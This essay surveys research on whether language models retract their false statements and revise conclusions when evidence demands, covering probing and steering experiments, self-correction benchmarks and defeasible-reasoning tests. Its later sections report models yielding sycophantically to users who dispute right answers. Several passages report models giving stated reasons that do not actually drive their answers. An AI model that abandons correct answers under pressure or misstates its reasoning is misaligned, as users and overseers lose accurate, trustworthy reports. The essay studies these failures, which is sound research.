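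In principle, a language model only has to append text. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, overwrites symbols on a tape. A transformer can imitate one by writing a log of the machine's steps. To find a square's current symbol, the transformer looks up the machine's last visit to that square and reads what the machine wrote then.

Kolaitis and Sengupta report that idealised transformers using this method can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The transformers can use a polynomial number of intermediate tokens for their working. So a model that cannot delete "the library is open" could still behave as if it had deleted it, by always using the latest entry. These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training may not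 find them.

The important difference between the two records is how a line's status is determined. In a proof, the marking definition determines it, and any conclusion drawn from an OUT line is also OUT.

Unlike a proof in an adaptive logic, a language model's context has no rule for withdrawing earlier claims. If the model writes "I take that back", it only adds more text to the context, and the effect of that text on the next answer depends on the model's weights. Dokme and Heck found that after a user replaces a value, the old value can still influence the model's choices.

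A language model's sixth job is therefore to act on its own verdicts. Dokme and Heck studied models that turn a user's requirements into database queries. One model left out a requirement 687 times. In 197 of these cases, their measurements suggested that the model had registered the requirement and did not favour a wrong value for it. Another 222 cases were too ambiguous to classify.

Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, found a similar gap between what models write and what they do. They asked models for code to predict outcomes such as whether a child reported to welfare services would be reported again. The prediction was meant to help officials decide whether to intervene, so it should estimate what would happen if they did not. Past records can mislead because officials intervened for some children, which may have changed the outcome.

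When five recent models received no guidance, 57% of their child-welfare responses mentioned this problem but came with code that didn't deal with it. Most of these responses included an honest warning that the predictions described risk under past practice, but they still left the user with the wrong predictions.

### How much work is the marking?

Suppose the record has 100 lines. Under the Reliability strategy, a program first has to find the minimal disjunctions of abnormalities. Even if every line were a disjunction of abnormalities, comparing each with every other would take 100 × 99 = 9,900 comparisons of small sets. Checking each line's condition against the unreliable set takes at most 100 more, for a total of at most 10,000, or n² for a record of n lines.

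A realistic record with ten disjunctions and ninety other lines needs far fewer, 90 + 90 = 180. An ordinary laptop can do either calculation in a small fraction of a second, so it could redo the marks after every message. In conversations of up to 2,000 turns, He and colleagues' program finds what a retraction affects in less than half a microsecond.

A transformer might not need a separate program for this. Applying the marking definition only requires checking whether there is a line of a certain kind and whether every line of another kind has some property. If the record is a table of lines and abnormalities, such questions belong to a class called AC⁰, which circuits of "and", "or" and "not" gates can answer in a fixed number of layers, however long the table is. Kolaitis and Sengupta don't discuss adaptive logic, but they report that idealised transformers can answer every question in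 AC⁰ without writing out intermediate steps, as long as their internal vectors can grow with the length of the text.

All of this assumes that someone has already recorded the conditions and derived line 6, which are the harder tasks for a language model.

### Stating what a claim presumes

Anyone who uses the conditional rule in a proof must write down a condition, but language models don't have to state their assumptions and often leave them out. In one test, Zhang and Coston told the models to use only the records of people for whom officials had not stepped in. This is valid only under certain assumptions, such as that the officials' decisions did not depend on anything relevant that is missing from the records. Among responses with suitable code, only 2.4% of those from six earlier models and 21.1% of those from the five newer ones named any such assumption.

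Nobody had asked the models to list their assumptions, so these figures measure how often they do so unprompted more than whether they can. The rate also varies a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 named an assumption in 29 of its 30 child-welfare responses.

Asking directly helps only partly. In *AssumptionMiner*, Wu (2026) examined short programs that a language model had written for 180 loosely worded tasks. One task was to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. The seven-line solution assumed, among other things, that the user wanted the numbers' positions and that there was exactly one such pair. Every program contained at least two unstated assumptions, with an average of 3.8.

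Wu then had models list the assumptions in each program. The score, with a maximum of 1, combined the share of reference assumptions a model found with the share of its own answers that were right. The best combination of open models scored 0.82 for naming the right kind of assumption but 0.66 for naming the specific assumption. The models were fairly old, and another model had written most of the reference list, so the gap between the two scores matters more than the exact figures.

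In the legal reasoning tests that *Know Your Limits* (2026) describes, the language models' most common error was to judge that a conclusion followed when the text had left it open. They filled the gap with their own assumptions, which in terms of the proof amounts to applying the conditional rule and leaving the condition column blank. Formal solvers made the opposite error, often finding that nothing followed because nobody had supplied the missing assumption.

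Even when a model writes down its reasons, its answer may depend little on them. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that a small model, Gemma-2-9B-IT, had solved correctly step by step. They altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. The altered step led to a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time on school arithmetic problems, but 40.9% of the time on a set of harder reasoning tasks. So on the easy problems, the model's answer mostly did not depend on the altered step. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites other studies in which models relied on a hint in the question without mentioning it.

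A model might therefore write that the library is open "because it is Tuesday" when it would have said so whatever the day. If the user then points out that it is Sunday, the stated reason no longer holds, but whatever produced the answer is still operating.

This is a serious problem if the model itself has to do the retracting. It is less serious if a separate program keeps the record and enforces it, because the program can withdraw a claim once its recorded grounds fail, whatever led the model to make it. Scientists similarly have to withdraw a result if the published argument for it fails, even if they first came to believe it on a hunch. The record has to be accurate about libraries, but not about the inside of the model.

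### Recognising that a presumption has failed

New information can weaken a claim, strengthen it or leave it unchanged, and its tone does not reliably show which. *DERELAB* (2026), a test of defeasible reasoning, includes updates that sound negative but have no bearing on the conclusion, to check whether models react to the wording instead of the logic. Adding "Sadly, the café next door is closed today" to the library proof should not affect any of its lines.

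Recognition seems easy when the new information openly replaces the old. He and colleagues tested GPT-4o on explicit edits to a set of premises, and it registered a removal in 4,355 of the 4,361 steps that took away a premise the conclusion depended on.

Ordinary talk is harder. The same researchers wrote a conversation in which three engineers track down a fault, and asked models to classify each of its 13 turns. Retraction depends on the four turns that changed the standing of a claim or brought in a new possibility. Claude Sonnet 4, with the current state of the map to help it, had the best average score on those turns, 0.83 out of 1, but it chose exactly the right set of operations only 30% of the time. Four turns is a very small sample, and newer models may do better.

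The wording of a presumption also affects how easily the model can recognise that it has failed. If the model records "today is not a holiday", it can easily match this against a message that says today is a holiday. But that record doesn't help if the user mentions a strike or a burst pipe, and no list of such events can be complete. The general presumption that today is no exception to the Tuesday hours covers all of them, but it leaves more for the model to infer. If the user writes that water is coming through the library ceiling, the model has to work out for itself that this might be an exception.

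## Do language models take back their own false statements unprompted?

In the library example, the assistant had to withdraw a claim because the user told it something new. But a model can also make a claim when it already has the information needed to reject it. Suppose someone asks a model to name a politician who was born in New York City, and it answers "Hillary Clinton". In a separate conversation, the same model correctly says that Clinton was born in Chicago. This is a case of internal dynamics, because the model only has to combine its answer with what it can already say about Clinton's birthplace to see that it should retract the answer.

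### Errors a model can recognise

Yang and Jia collected answers of this kind from three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, using two sets of questions. The WIKIDATA questions ask for a person with a given profession and birthplace. The CELEBRITY questions ask for a child of a lesser-known parent, as in "Name a child of Joe Jackson".

The researchers asked each model separate questions about the facts behind its answers, such as where a person was born. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies contradicted the original question's requirements. They also included right answers that the model could verify, to see whether it would retract those too. Then they put each question and answer back into the context, as if the model had just written the answer, and let the model continue.

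A larger model judged whether the continuation acknowledged the error, and it agreed with human judges on 77 of 80 examples. Indirect acknowledgments counted as retractions. For example, if the question asked for a football manager from Sydney, the reply could name someone and add that he was born in Melbourne. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses a finer scheme that separates taking a claim back from replacing it with another.

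In the table, *recall* is the share of wrong answers that the model retracted, and *precision* is the share of its retractions that concerned wrong answers.

| Model | Recall, WIKIDATA | Precision, WIKIDATA | Recall, CELEBRITY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 90% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11% | 88% | 3% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 13% | 99% | 1.5% |

The models rarely retracted statements, but their retractions were usually correct. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, did better on its own WIKIDATA set, with 53% recall and 91% precision.

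The wording of the question also made a large difference, so no single figure describes how often a model retracts. Llama 3.1 8B retracted 26% of its wrong answers when the question began "Name a", 46% when it began "Can you name", and only 6% when it ended "Just name one".

### The belief probe

When a model doesn't retract an answer it can recognise as wrong, it might have detected the error without reporting it, or it might not have detected the error at all. Yang and Jia looked inside the models to try to find out which.

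Each layer of a language model turns each token into a long list of numbers. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of those numbers, with the weights chosen to tell two kinds of example apart. Yang and Jia trained probes on 2,400 answers to trivia and science questions, half right and half wrong. None of this training material involved retraction. They then applied the probes to the models' own answers and called the score the model's *belief* that its answer was correct.

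The score was a poor predictor of whether an answer was correct. Many wrong answers scored as high as right ones, even though the model could recognise the errors when asked separately. The score predicted retraction much better, as models tended to retract low-scoring answers and keep high-scoring ones, whether or not they were correct.

This favours the explanation that the model doesn't detect the error as it answers. General uncertainty doesn't seem to explain retraction. For Llama 3.1 8B, three measures of uncertainty scored between 0.50 and 0.53 as predictors of retraction, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

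To test whether the signal causes retraction, Yang and Jia *steered* the models by changing their internal numbers. They averaged the numbers for right trivia answers, did the same for wrong ones, and took the difference. They added this difference to a model's numbers, or subtracted it from them, at the last token of its answer. Subtracting it made the models retract more than 70% of the answers in the test sets, while adding it brought retraction close to zero.

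Subtracting it everywhere doesn't work as a remedy, though, because Llama 3.1 8B then retracted 93% of its wrong answers on WIKIDATA but also about 87% of its right ones.

### Stopping too soon

A model that stops writing right after its answer cannot retract it. Llama 3.1 8B stopped there for 74% of WIKIDATA answers. Negative steering cut this to 0.2%, and positive steering raised it to 99%. The negatively steered model tended to add facts such as the person's birthplace, which could conflict with the answer it had just given.

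Yang and Jia therefore tried adding the word "is" after the answer, so that the model had to continue from "Hillary Clinton is". For Llama 3.1 8B on WIKIDATA, this raised recall from 26% to 57%, while precision fell from 90% to 83%. It didn't help the same model on CELEBRITY, or either of the other models, which had stopped early much less often and usually kept writing without retracting.

Steering must therefore do more than keep the model writing. When a transformer processes a token, its *attention* mechanism gives each earlier token a weight, which determines how much that token contributes, and a value, which is what it contributes. Yang and Jia copied either the weights or the values from a negatively steered run of Llama 3.1 8B into an unsteered run, with "is" added in both runs. On WIKIDATA, copying the weights raised recall only from 57% to 59%, while copying the values raised it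 to 98%. So steering works mainly by changing what later tokens take from the answer, and much less by changing how much weight they give it.

The auditor was in a similar position just after the caretaker's report, before she derived the contradiction about the safe. A model that can answer "Chicago" when asked for the birthplace has the information to derive a similar contradiction. Writing the answer down puts the conflicting fact into the context, where the model can use it.

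### Fine-tuning and selective steering

Yang and Jia also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples that ended "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer". On WIKIDATA, recall rose from 26% to 85% and precision fell from 90% to 78%. The probe's scores matched the facts better, and steering in the same direction still controlled whether the model retracted. They conclude that fine-tuning made the model's beliefs more accurate instead of just teaching it to use those phrases.

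Another method worked without changing the model's weights. A second probe, trained on the model's own right and wrong answers, classified each answer as right or wrong. A program then steered the model towards retracting answers classified as wrong and away from retracting the others. This achieved 74% recall and 81% precision.

Half of the WIKIDATA test answers were right, so we can also work out how many right answers the model took back under each method.

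| Llama 3.1 8B on WIKIDATA | Wrong answers retracted | Right answers retracted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 26% | 3% | 90% |
| Negative steering everywhere | 93% | 87% | 52% |
| Fine-tuned | 85% | 24% | 78% |
| Steering guided by a probe | 74% | 18% | 81% |

Fine-tuning, which changes the weights, and guided steering, which changes the inference procedure, have roughly the same effect here. Both need someone to supply answers labelled right or wrong. The second probe was only about 82% accurate, which limits how well it can guide steering.

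The precision figures would be much lower in ordinary use, where most answers to easy questions are right. Suppose that nine answers in ten are right and the model retracts right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the table. Precision would then be about 50% for the unchanged model, 28% for the fine-tuned model and 31% for guided steering, so most retractions with either method would withdraw true statements. A user might reasonably prefer a model that fails to retract some errors to one that retracts almost a quarter of its correct answers.

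### Does the probe measure belief?

Yang and Jia conclude that a model fails to retract a wrong answer when its internal state represents the answer as correct. They have good evidence that the probe they use to detect this picks up something that affects retraction. They trained it without any examples of retraction, yet shifting the model's activations along the corresponding direction changes whether the model retracts.

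The effect extends to arithmetic. Researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B around the point of the first mistake in 188 of its wrong solutions to school maths problems. With negative steering, the model reached the right answer in 38% of cases. Positive steering should have made it stick to its mistake, but it still reached the right answer in 18% of cases. Some of the improvement may therefore come from disturbing the model in either direction, while the direction of steering accounts for about 20 percentage points.

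But "belief" usually means more than this. We expect a person who believes that Clinton was born in New York to say so when asked and to reason accordingly. These models give the opposite answer in a separate conversation. Yang and Jia allow for this by calling the belief "momentary", but if a person who knew that Clinton was born in Chicago blurted out her name, we would probably call it a slip.

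The probe might measure something other than belief. It learned to separate right trivia answers from wrong ones that another language model had written, so its score could reflect how well an answer seems to fit the question, or whether similar text tends to precede a correction. Either would help to predict retraction, and changing either might cause it. Evidence that steering also changes what the model infers from its answer, or how it acts on it, would help support the word "belief", but Yang and Jia looked mainly at the text that immediately followed the answer.

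Recall also depended on wording, ranging from 6% to 46% across three ways of asking the same thing. Yang and Jia do not report whether the probe's scores changed too. If the scores stayed the same, something other than "belief" strongly influences whether the model retracts.

"Correctness signal" would be a safer name, though the name doesn't affect the main finding that the signal misses many errors the model can identify when asked. If that finding is right, instructing a model to admit its mistakes may do little unless the instruction also makes it check for them.

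### The same mistake from someone else

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compares how models handle their own errors and other people's. In one version of each test, the user's message contains a mistake, such as "The answer is 3" after the question "What is 1 + 1?" In the other, the model's reply already begins with the same false statement, and the model continues from there.

Tsui measures how much worse a model does when the error is its own. If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error but 20% of the time after the same error in its own reply, its success rate has fallen by three-quarters, so its *blind spot* is 75%. Across 14 models without special training for long reasoning, the average blind spot was 64.5%. The tests ranged from 286 trivial questions to 448 harder problems with real errors from language models' solutions.

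The models evidently had the knowledge to correct many of these errors. Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, without any training. Tsui attributes the problem to the examples that developers use for fine-tuning, which mostly show polished answers. In five ordinary fine-tuning collections, the typical example contains no word such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two collections that reasoning models generated, the typical examples contain 30 and 170 such words.

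The 64.5% figure applies to errors that an experimenter planted, many of which the model would never have made itself. Tsui also examined errors that models had made and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, possibly because they did not know enough to correct the rest.

Tsui treats this range as a minimum. Even so, it suggests that models might know about only a small part of the errors they fail to withdraw. Yang and Jia cannot determine how large that part is, because they deliberately kept only errors the model could recognise.

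### What happens after "wait"?

Yang and Jia left out *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer. These models often interrupt themselves with phrases like "Wait, that's not right". Tsui found that their blind spot was small and sometimes negative, so in some cases they were slightly better at correcting their own errors than a user's. The next question is whether these interruptions change the models' final answers.

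In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems, with 3,427 solutions from each model. They used a language model to mark every point where the working reached a possible final answer, and called the text between consecutive answers a *reflection*.

More than 90% of reflections ended with the same answer or another correct one. For most models, fewer than 2% of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflections took up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

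A right answer needs no retraction, so what happens after a wrong answer is more informative. Kang and colleagues report that in two small models they had fine-tuned on long solutions, the next answer after a wrong one was right only 3.6% to 5.9% of the time.

That is still low, but it measures correction, which is harder than retraction. A model that replaces one wrong answer with another has retracted the first without reaching the right one. The method also misses mistakes that a model repairs before its first full answer. *Oops, Wait* (2026) similarly separates reasoning before the probability of the answer jumps from reasoning after it. It finds that "wait" tends to introduce a change or extension of the reasoning before the jump and a check or summary after it.

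d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy anywhere in the working. They examined more than a million solutions, mostly from small models, and found such changes in 6.3% of them. For their smallest model, solutions with a change of strategy were right 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for the rest.

That comparison is misleading, because most of the changes occurred in sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved. On maths problems, 14% of solutions were right after a change of strategy and 33% without one, while on crossword clues the figures were 20% and 10%. A model may also be more likely to change strategy when it is already failing. But in maths, a gap of about eight percentage points remained when d'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared solutions to the same problem.

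The researchers then prompted the models to reconsider by running each problem again with a message that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". On maths, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The models corrected 50,574 wrong answers and replaced 23,500 right answers with wrong ones. These were about 23% of the initially wrong answers and about 23% of the initially right ones, which were about half as numerous.

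The prompt may still have changed more wrong answers than right ones, since a model can replace one wrong answer with another. But it also made the model abandon nearly a quarter of its right answers, because it is much easier to make a model reconsider than to make it reconsider only when it should. Negative steering had the same problem to a greater degree.

### Noticing a conflict and keeping the answer

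In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures or arrangements of characters stand for a word or phrase. They tracked each model's current answer, the clues it was using and whether the answer fitted those clues.

Models often noticed a conflict but then failed at the sixth job from the previous section, acting on their own verdicts. After noting a conflict, they made no effective revision in 33% to 67% of solutions, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 noted conflicts in 46.5% of its solutions and made an effective revision in 46.2% of those.

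A revision counted as effective only if it improved the answer or the reasoning behind it, so a model that abandoned a bad answer without replacing it might get no credit. Another experiment by Guo and colleagues separates retraction from correction more clearly. It used cases in which two Qwen models had a wrong answer and had noted a conflict. The researchers restarted each model from that point, once with its earlier reasoning and once with only the puzzle and a summary of the evidence and the conflict.

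| | Kept the wrong answer | Reached the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus, with earlier reasoning | 56.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus, without it | 25.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, with earlier reasoning | 47.7% | 11.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, without it | 9.1% | 15.9% |

Removing the earlier reasoning made the models much more likely to give up a wrong answer but only slightly better at finding the right one, so accuracy alone greatly understates the effect. It seems a model's own earlier text can keep it from withdrawing a claim even after it has noted evidence against it. Removing the reasoning also led to more errors where the original answer had been right. The experiment covered only 60 cases for one model and 44 for the other.

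Guo and colleagues could study only the reasoning that the models displayed. It averaged 105 characters per puzzle for GPT-5.6 Sol, about a sentence or two, and more than 19,000 for Kimi K3. The models may have noticed and withdrawn errors during reasoning that only their developers can see.

None of these experiments covers the leading models of December 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. But the test graded finished work and did not measure how often the models retracted false statements. The opening of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the model's progress in coding, knowledge work and problem-solving, and doesn't give a retraction rate either. A newer model may make fewer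 false statements and still be just as unlikely to take back the ones it makes.

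## Do language models change a conclusion when the evidence calls for it, and only then?

The models in the previous section often failed to withdraw claims that they could recognise as false when asked separately. In conversation, the reason to withdraw a claim often comes from someone else, as when the library user remembers that today is a public holiday. The model can then mistakenly keep a claim that the new information defeats, or drop one that the new information does not defeat. If a test checks for only one of these mistakes, a model can get full marks by always withdrawing its claims or by never withdrawing them, depending on which mistake the test covers.

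### An essay to finish

*Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models keep conclusions they should withdraw or withdraw conclusions they should keep, using a task that the psychologist Ruth Byrne had used on people in 1989. The model reads that a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one. It should conclude that she will study late.

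Then the model reads a third premise. In one version, the premise is that she will study late in the library if it stays open. Most people now answer that she may or may not study late, because the premise makes them think the library might close. In the other, the premise is that she will study late in the library if she has textbooks to read. This only gives her another reason to go, so the original conclusion stands.

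The test has 1,074 questions on which the model should give up its conclusion and 670 on which it should keep it. Wilie and colleagues ran about 30 models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, and averaged each model's accuracy on the two sets. The best averages were about 50%. A model that always kept its first conclusion would also average 50%, with 100% on one set and 0% on the other. Models that were better at revising conclusions were typically worse at keeping the ones they should have kept, and asking models to reason step by step hardly helped.

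The models tested were from 2024. The answer key is also debatable, because the question is what "necessarily" follows from the premises. In classical logic, the first two premises imply that the student will study late, no matter what other premises are added. A model that keeps its conclusion may therefore be answering the question as written, while most people treat the first premise as a rule with exceptions.

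### Invented words and checked answers

*DERELAB* states explicitly that its rules have exceptions, and it uses newer models. Its problems are about invented things, such as a Kitylu or a Zibber, so a model has to reason from the premises rather than rely on what it learned about the world in training.

A problem in this style might state that tools are generally made of titanium, that titanium objects are generally heavy, and that the Zibber is a tool. When asked whether the Zibber is heavy, the model should answer "yes". It then receives further facts one at a time, such as that the Zibber is an exception to one of the rules or that it is red. Sometimes two experts disagree, and the model is told which one is more reliable. After each update, the model answers "yes", "no" or "unknown".

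A program works out the expected answer at every turn by tracing which chains of rules still connect the object to the property. It lets specific information override general information, and returns "unknown" if opposing chains are evenly matched.

The main test set contains 900 conversations and 18,390 questions. A third of the conversations use *default reasoning*, with chains of rules like those about the Zibber. The rest use *inheritance*, in which a property passes from a category to its members unless something blocks it.

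The researchers tested nine models, one of them both with and without *extended thinking*, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. For turns where the model's previous answer was "yes", they compared its accuracy after supporting evidence and after defeating evidence, and called the difference the *bias gap*. On default reasoning, they also asked whether each update strengthened the claim, weakened it or had no effect.

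| Default reasoning | Right after supporting evidence | Right after defeating evidence | Called the defeating evidence "weakening" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.7% | 14.9% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 30.7% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, extended thinking | 88.1% | 87.3% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 97.0% |

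The other four models were Llama 3.1 8B and three smaller versions of Gemma 4. On both kinds of problem, nearly all the models did better when new evidence supported their answer than when it defeated it. GPT-5.1 revised correctly on only 3.5% of the default-reasoning turns where evidence defeated its answer.

That figure describes GPT-5.1 answering without reasoning first. Every model was instructed to output a single word, and only GPT-5-mini and the thinking version of Qwen3-32B reasoned beforehand. GPT-5.1 might do much better if it could work through the rules first. With extended thinking, Qwen3-32B's bias gap fell from 0.67 to about 0.01.

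Most of that change came from accuracy when revision was needed, which rose from 30.7% to 87.3%. But accuracy after supporting evidence fell from 97.6% to 88.1%. A model that nearly always answers "yes" will do well when "yes" is right, so the earlier 97.6% was partly due to the model's tendency not to revise. The average of the two accuracies rose from 64% to 88%, which measures the improvement better than the gap alone.

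### Does "no" mean retraction or denial?

GPT-5-mini labelled the defeating evidence "weakening" 95.4% of the time but gave the expected answer to the main question only 20.3% of the time. *DERELAB* interprets this as the model recognising what the evidence does but not acting on it. Another explanation depends on what "no" means.

The test counts "no" as the correct answer for a defeated claim. Suppose the update is that the Zibber is an exception to the rule that titanium objects are heavy. This undercuts the argument that the Zibber is heavy, but gives no reason to think it is light. A careful reasoner would withdraw the claim without denying it, as Mara did with the library's closing time. The natural one-word answer is "unknown", which the test marks as wrong.

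However, the models are asked whether the information supports the hypothesis. If the question is read literally, "no" is a fair answer because the support has gone. But if "no" means that the Zibber isn't heavy, there is good reason not to give that answer. The instructions for default reasoning don't specify which meaning applies.

The instructions for the inheritance problems tell the model to answer "no" if something explicitly blocks the property and "unknown" if it cannot determine the answer. On those problems, GPT-5-mini answered correctly after 99.7% of defeating updates, and GPT-5.1 after 71.2%. The researchers attribute the difference between the two kinds of problem to the greater variety of updates in default reasoning, which may well be part of the explanation. But GPT-5-mini's jump from 20.3% on default reasoning to 99.7% on inheritance would also be expected if the meaning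 of "no" had been unclear in the default-reasoning problems.

*DERELAB* describes models like GPT-5-mini as still answering "yes", but it doesn't report how many of the wrong answers were "yes" and how many were "unknown". It does report how often models wrongly ended with the answer they had started with, in stretches of conversation where the correct answer changed between the beginning and the end. In default reasoning, GPT-5.1 did this in 43% of these stretches, and GPT-5-mini in only 2%.

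All the models saw the same updates, but they differed in how often they were still answering "yes" when supporting evidence arrived. Gemma 4 31B, which usually revised correctly, was answering "yes" before 886 of the supporting updates, compared with 799 for GPT-5-mini and 1,270 for GPT-5.1. So GPT-5.1, unlike GPT-5-mini, was apparently still answering "yes" in hundreds of places where Gemma had stopped.

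This suggests that many of GPT-5-mini's wrong answers were "unknown". If so, it withdrew claims much more often than its score indicates, and it was also consistent in calling the evidence "weakening". GPT-5.1's failure to withdraw claims seems largely real, although its true rate of retraction may also be higher than 3.5%.

### Asking about the evidence first

The researchers asked six models, none of them from OpenAI, what the new evidence does to the claim and then whether the claim still holds. Asking in this order did not improve revision. Qwen3-32B's bias gap grew from 0.67 to 0.82, one Gemma model's grew from zero to 0.26, and Gemma 4 31B's hardly changed.

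The models also became worse at describing the evidence. Gemma 4 31B correctly labelled 97.0% of defeating updates as "weakening" when it gave its verdict on the claim first, but only 26.4% when it had to label the updates first. After answering "no", it could presumably infer easily that the evidence had weakened the claim, so the 97.0% doesn't show that it had worked out the effect of the evidence before reaching its verdict.

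That explanation fits GPT-5-mini less well because it rarely answered "no", but a move to "unknown" could have provided the same cue. The researchers didn't test GPT-5-mini in the reversed order.

### Changing for no good reason

Some updates in *DERELAB* should not change the answer. In the tree-shaped inheritance problems, for example, an exception for one branch does not affect the members of another. On the easier trees, Llama 3.1 8B switched to a wrong answer after 36% of irrelevant updates, compared with 0.9% for GPT-5.1 and 0.3% for Gemma 4 31B. Llama's confidence in the right answer also moved more after irrelevant updates than after relevant ones.

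Older models had similar trouble with irrelevant text. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo science questions paired with passages written for other questions. The model's average stated confidence fell from 85% to 71%, and its accuracy from 67% to 53%, although the passages gave it no reason to change its answers.

Models can also give up a well-supported claim because of one odd report. In *Epistemology of Language Models*, Kim and Thorne (2024) gave models observations that conflicted with basic science, such as a kidney that was not in the abdomen, and asked whether to revise the general fact or the statement that nobody had made a mistake or misidentified anything. GPT-4 chose to revise the fact about kidneys.

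The wording of the question probably made the results worse. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, protected the general fact in 83% of cases when Kim and Thorne asked for the best explanation of an odd observation, but in only 7% when they asked which statement to revise. The choice is nearly the same, but the second question asks the model to reject a sentence containing "no", which is easy to get wrong. As with the meaning of "no" in the Zibber problems, the test can end up measuring how well the model reads the question rather than how it revises beliefs.

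### How much should disagreement count?

A model's response to an irrelevant fact is easy to score because the fact should not change its conclusion. Its response to disagreement is harder to score because disagreement can itself be evidence. If a colleague who is usually right about opening hours says the library closes at six, Mara has some reason to doubt that it closes at eight.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, compared how much models respond to disagreement with how much they should. The researchers asked a model which of two latitudes was right for a city and recorded its confidence in its choice. They then told it what another model had answered and how often that model was right. This second model was fictitious, so the researchers could set its answer and accuracy.

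With two options, the ideal response can be calculated. Suppose the model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The case where the model is right and the adviser wrong has weight 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the reverse case has weight 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The model's confidence should fall to 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%, and it should keep its answer. In general, it should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

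Gemma 3 12B, the model that Kumaran and colleagues studied most closely, switched far too readily when it could not see its earlier answer.

| Adviser's accuracy | An ideal reasoner switches if its confidence is below | Gemma 3 12B usually switched if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The first row is the clearest case of the model yielding to disagreement for no reason. With two options, an adviser that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so its disagreement should have no effect. On average, opposing advice reduced the model's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have. Supporting advice had almost exactly the right effect.

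The model changed its answer much less often when its earlier answer was visible. After opposing advice, it changed its answer in 39% of cases when the earlier one was visible and 85% when it was hidden. Across all kinds of advice, the rates were 13.1% and 32.5%. Showing the earlier answer also raised the model's confidence when it had received no new information.

When the researchers gave the model easy questions and replaced its right answer with a wrong one, it usually changed the answer, so it was not simply copying the visible text. Its tendency to keep a visible answer also disappeared when they told it that the answer came from a different model. It then changed the answer 33% of the time with the answer visible and 31% with it hidden. Larger models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, were also more likely to keep their answers when those answers were visible.

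*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds a related effect in six newer open-weight models. The models were up to 26% more confident in an answer when it was their own than when it came from a user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence rating reduced the overconfidence without further training. In Tsui's experiments, described in the previous section, models were also better at correcting a mistake when it appeared in the user's message.

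Gemma 3 12B gave too much weight both to its own visible answer and to opposing advice, and these two errors partly cancelled out. After opposing advice, its final confidence was about 9 percentage points too high when its answer was visible and 30 points too low when the answer was hidden. Hiding a model's earlier answers might therefore make it less likely to stick to them but worse overall at judging whether to retract them.

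### Giving way to pressure

The advisers in that experiment had a stated accuracy, but users seldom do, and they may simply insist that they are right. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth *sycophancy*.

In SycEval, a well-known test that Fanous and colleagues published in 2025, a model answers questions in mathematics and medicine, and a challenger then disputes its answers. According to *FIGS* (2026), the challenges have four levels. The challenger first contradicts the model, then adds a claim to expertise, then a justification, and finally an invented citation. Any change from a right answer to a wrong one, or from a wrong answer to a right one, counts as sycophancy.

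*PARROT* (2025) gives SycEval's overall rate of sycophancy as nearly 58%, but most of the changes counted were from a wrong answer to a right one. A model that corrects a mistake after a sound objection therefore raises this rate. *FIGS* objects to this, though it notes that SycEval also reports changes to right answers and changes to wrong answers separately.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses the same test but focuses on changes from right to wrong. This is an improvement, because no sound argument should persuade a model to give up a right answer in mathematics. Changes from wrong to right are still hard to interpret, because a model that gives way to every objection will also correct many of its wrong answers without weighing any argument. To distinguish it from a model that responds to reasons, we need to test both with objections that contain no reason.

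Whether a model gives way also depends on how the challenge is presented. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), Kim and Khashabi collected conflicting answers to multiple-choice questions and used one answer to challenge the other. According to the summary of their results in *Sweet Talkers* (2026), models were significantly more likely to give way when the challenge came as feedback in a conversation than when the task was to evaluate the answers. A program that checks claims could use this by showing the model the old claim and the objection side by side, without presenting either as the user's reply.

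### How much evidence is behind the answer?

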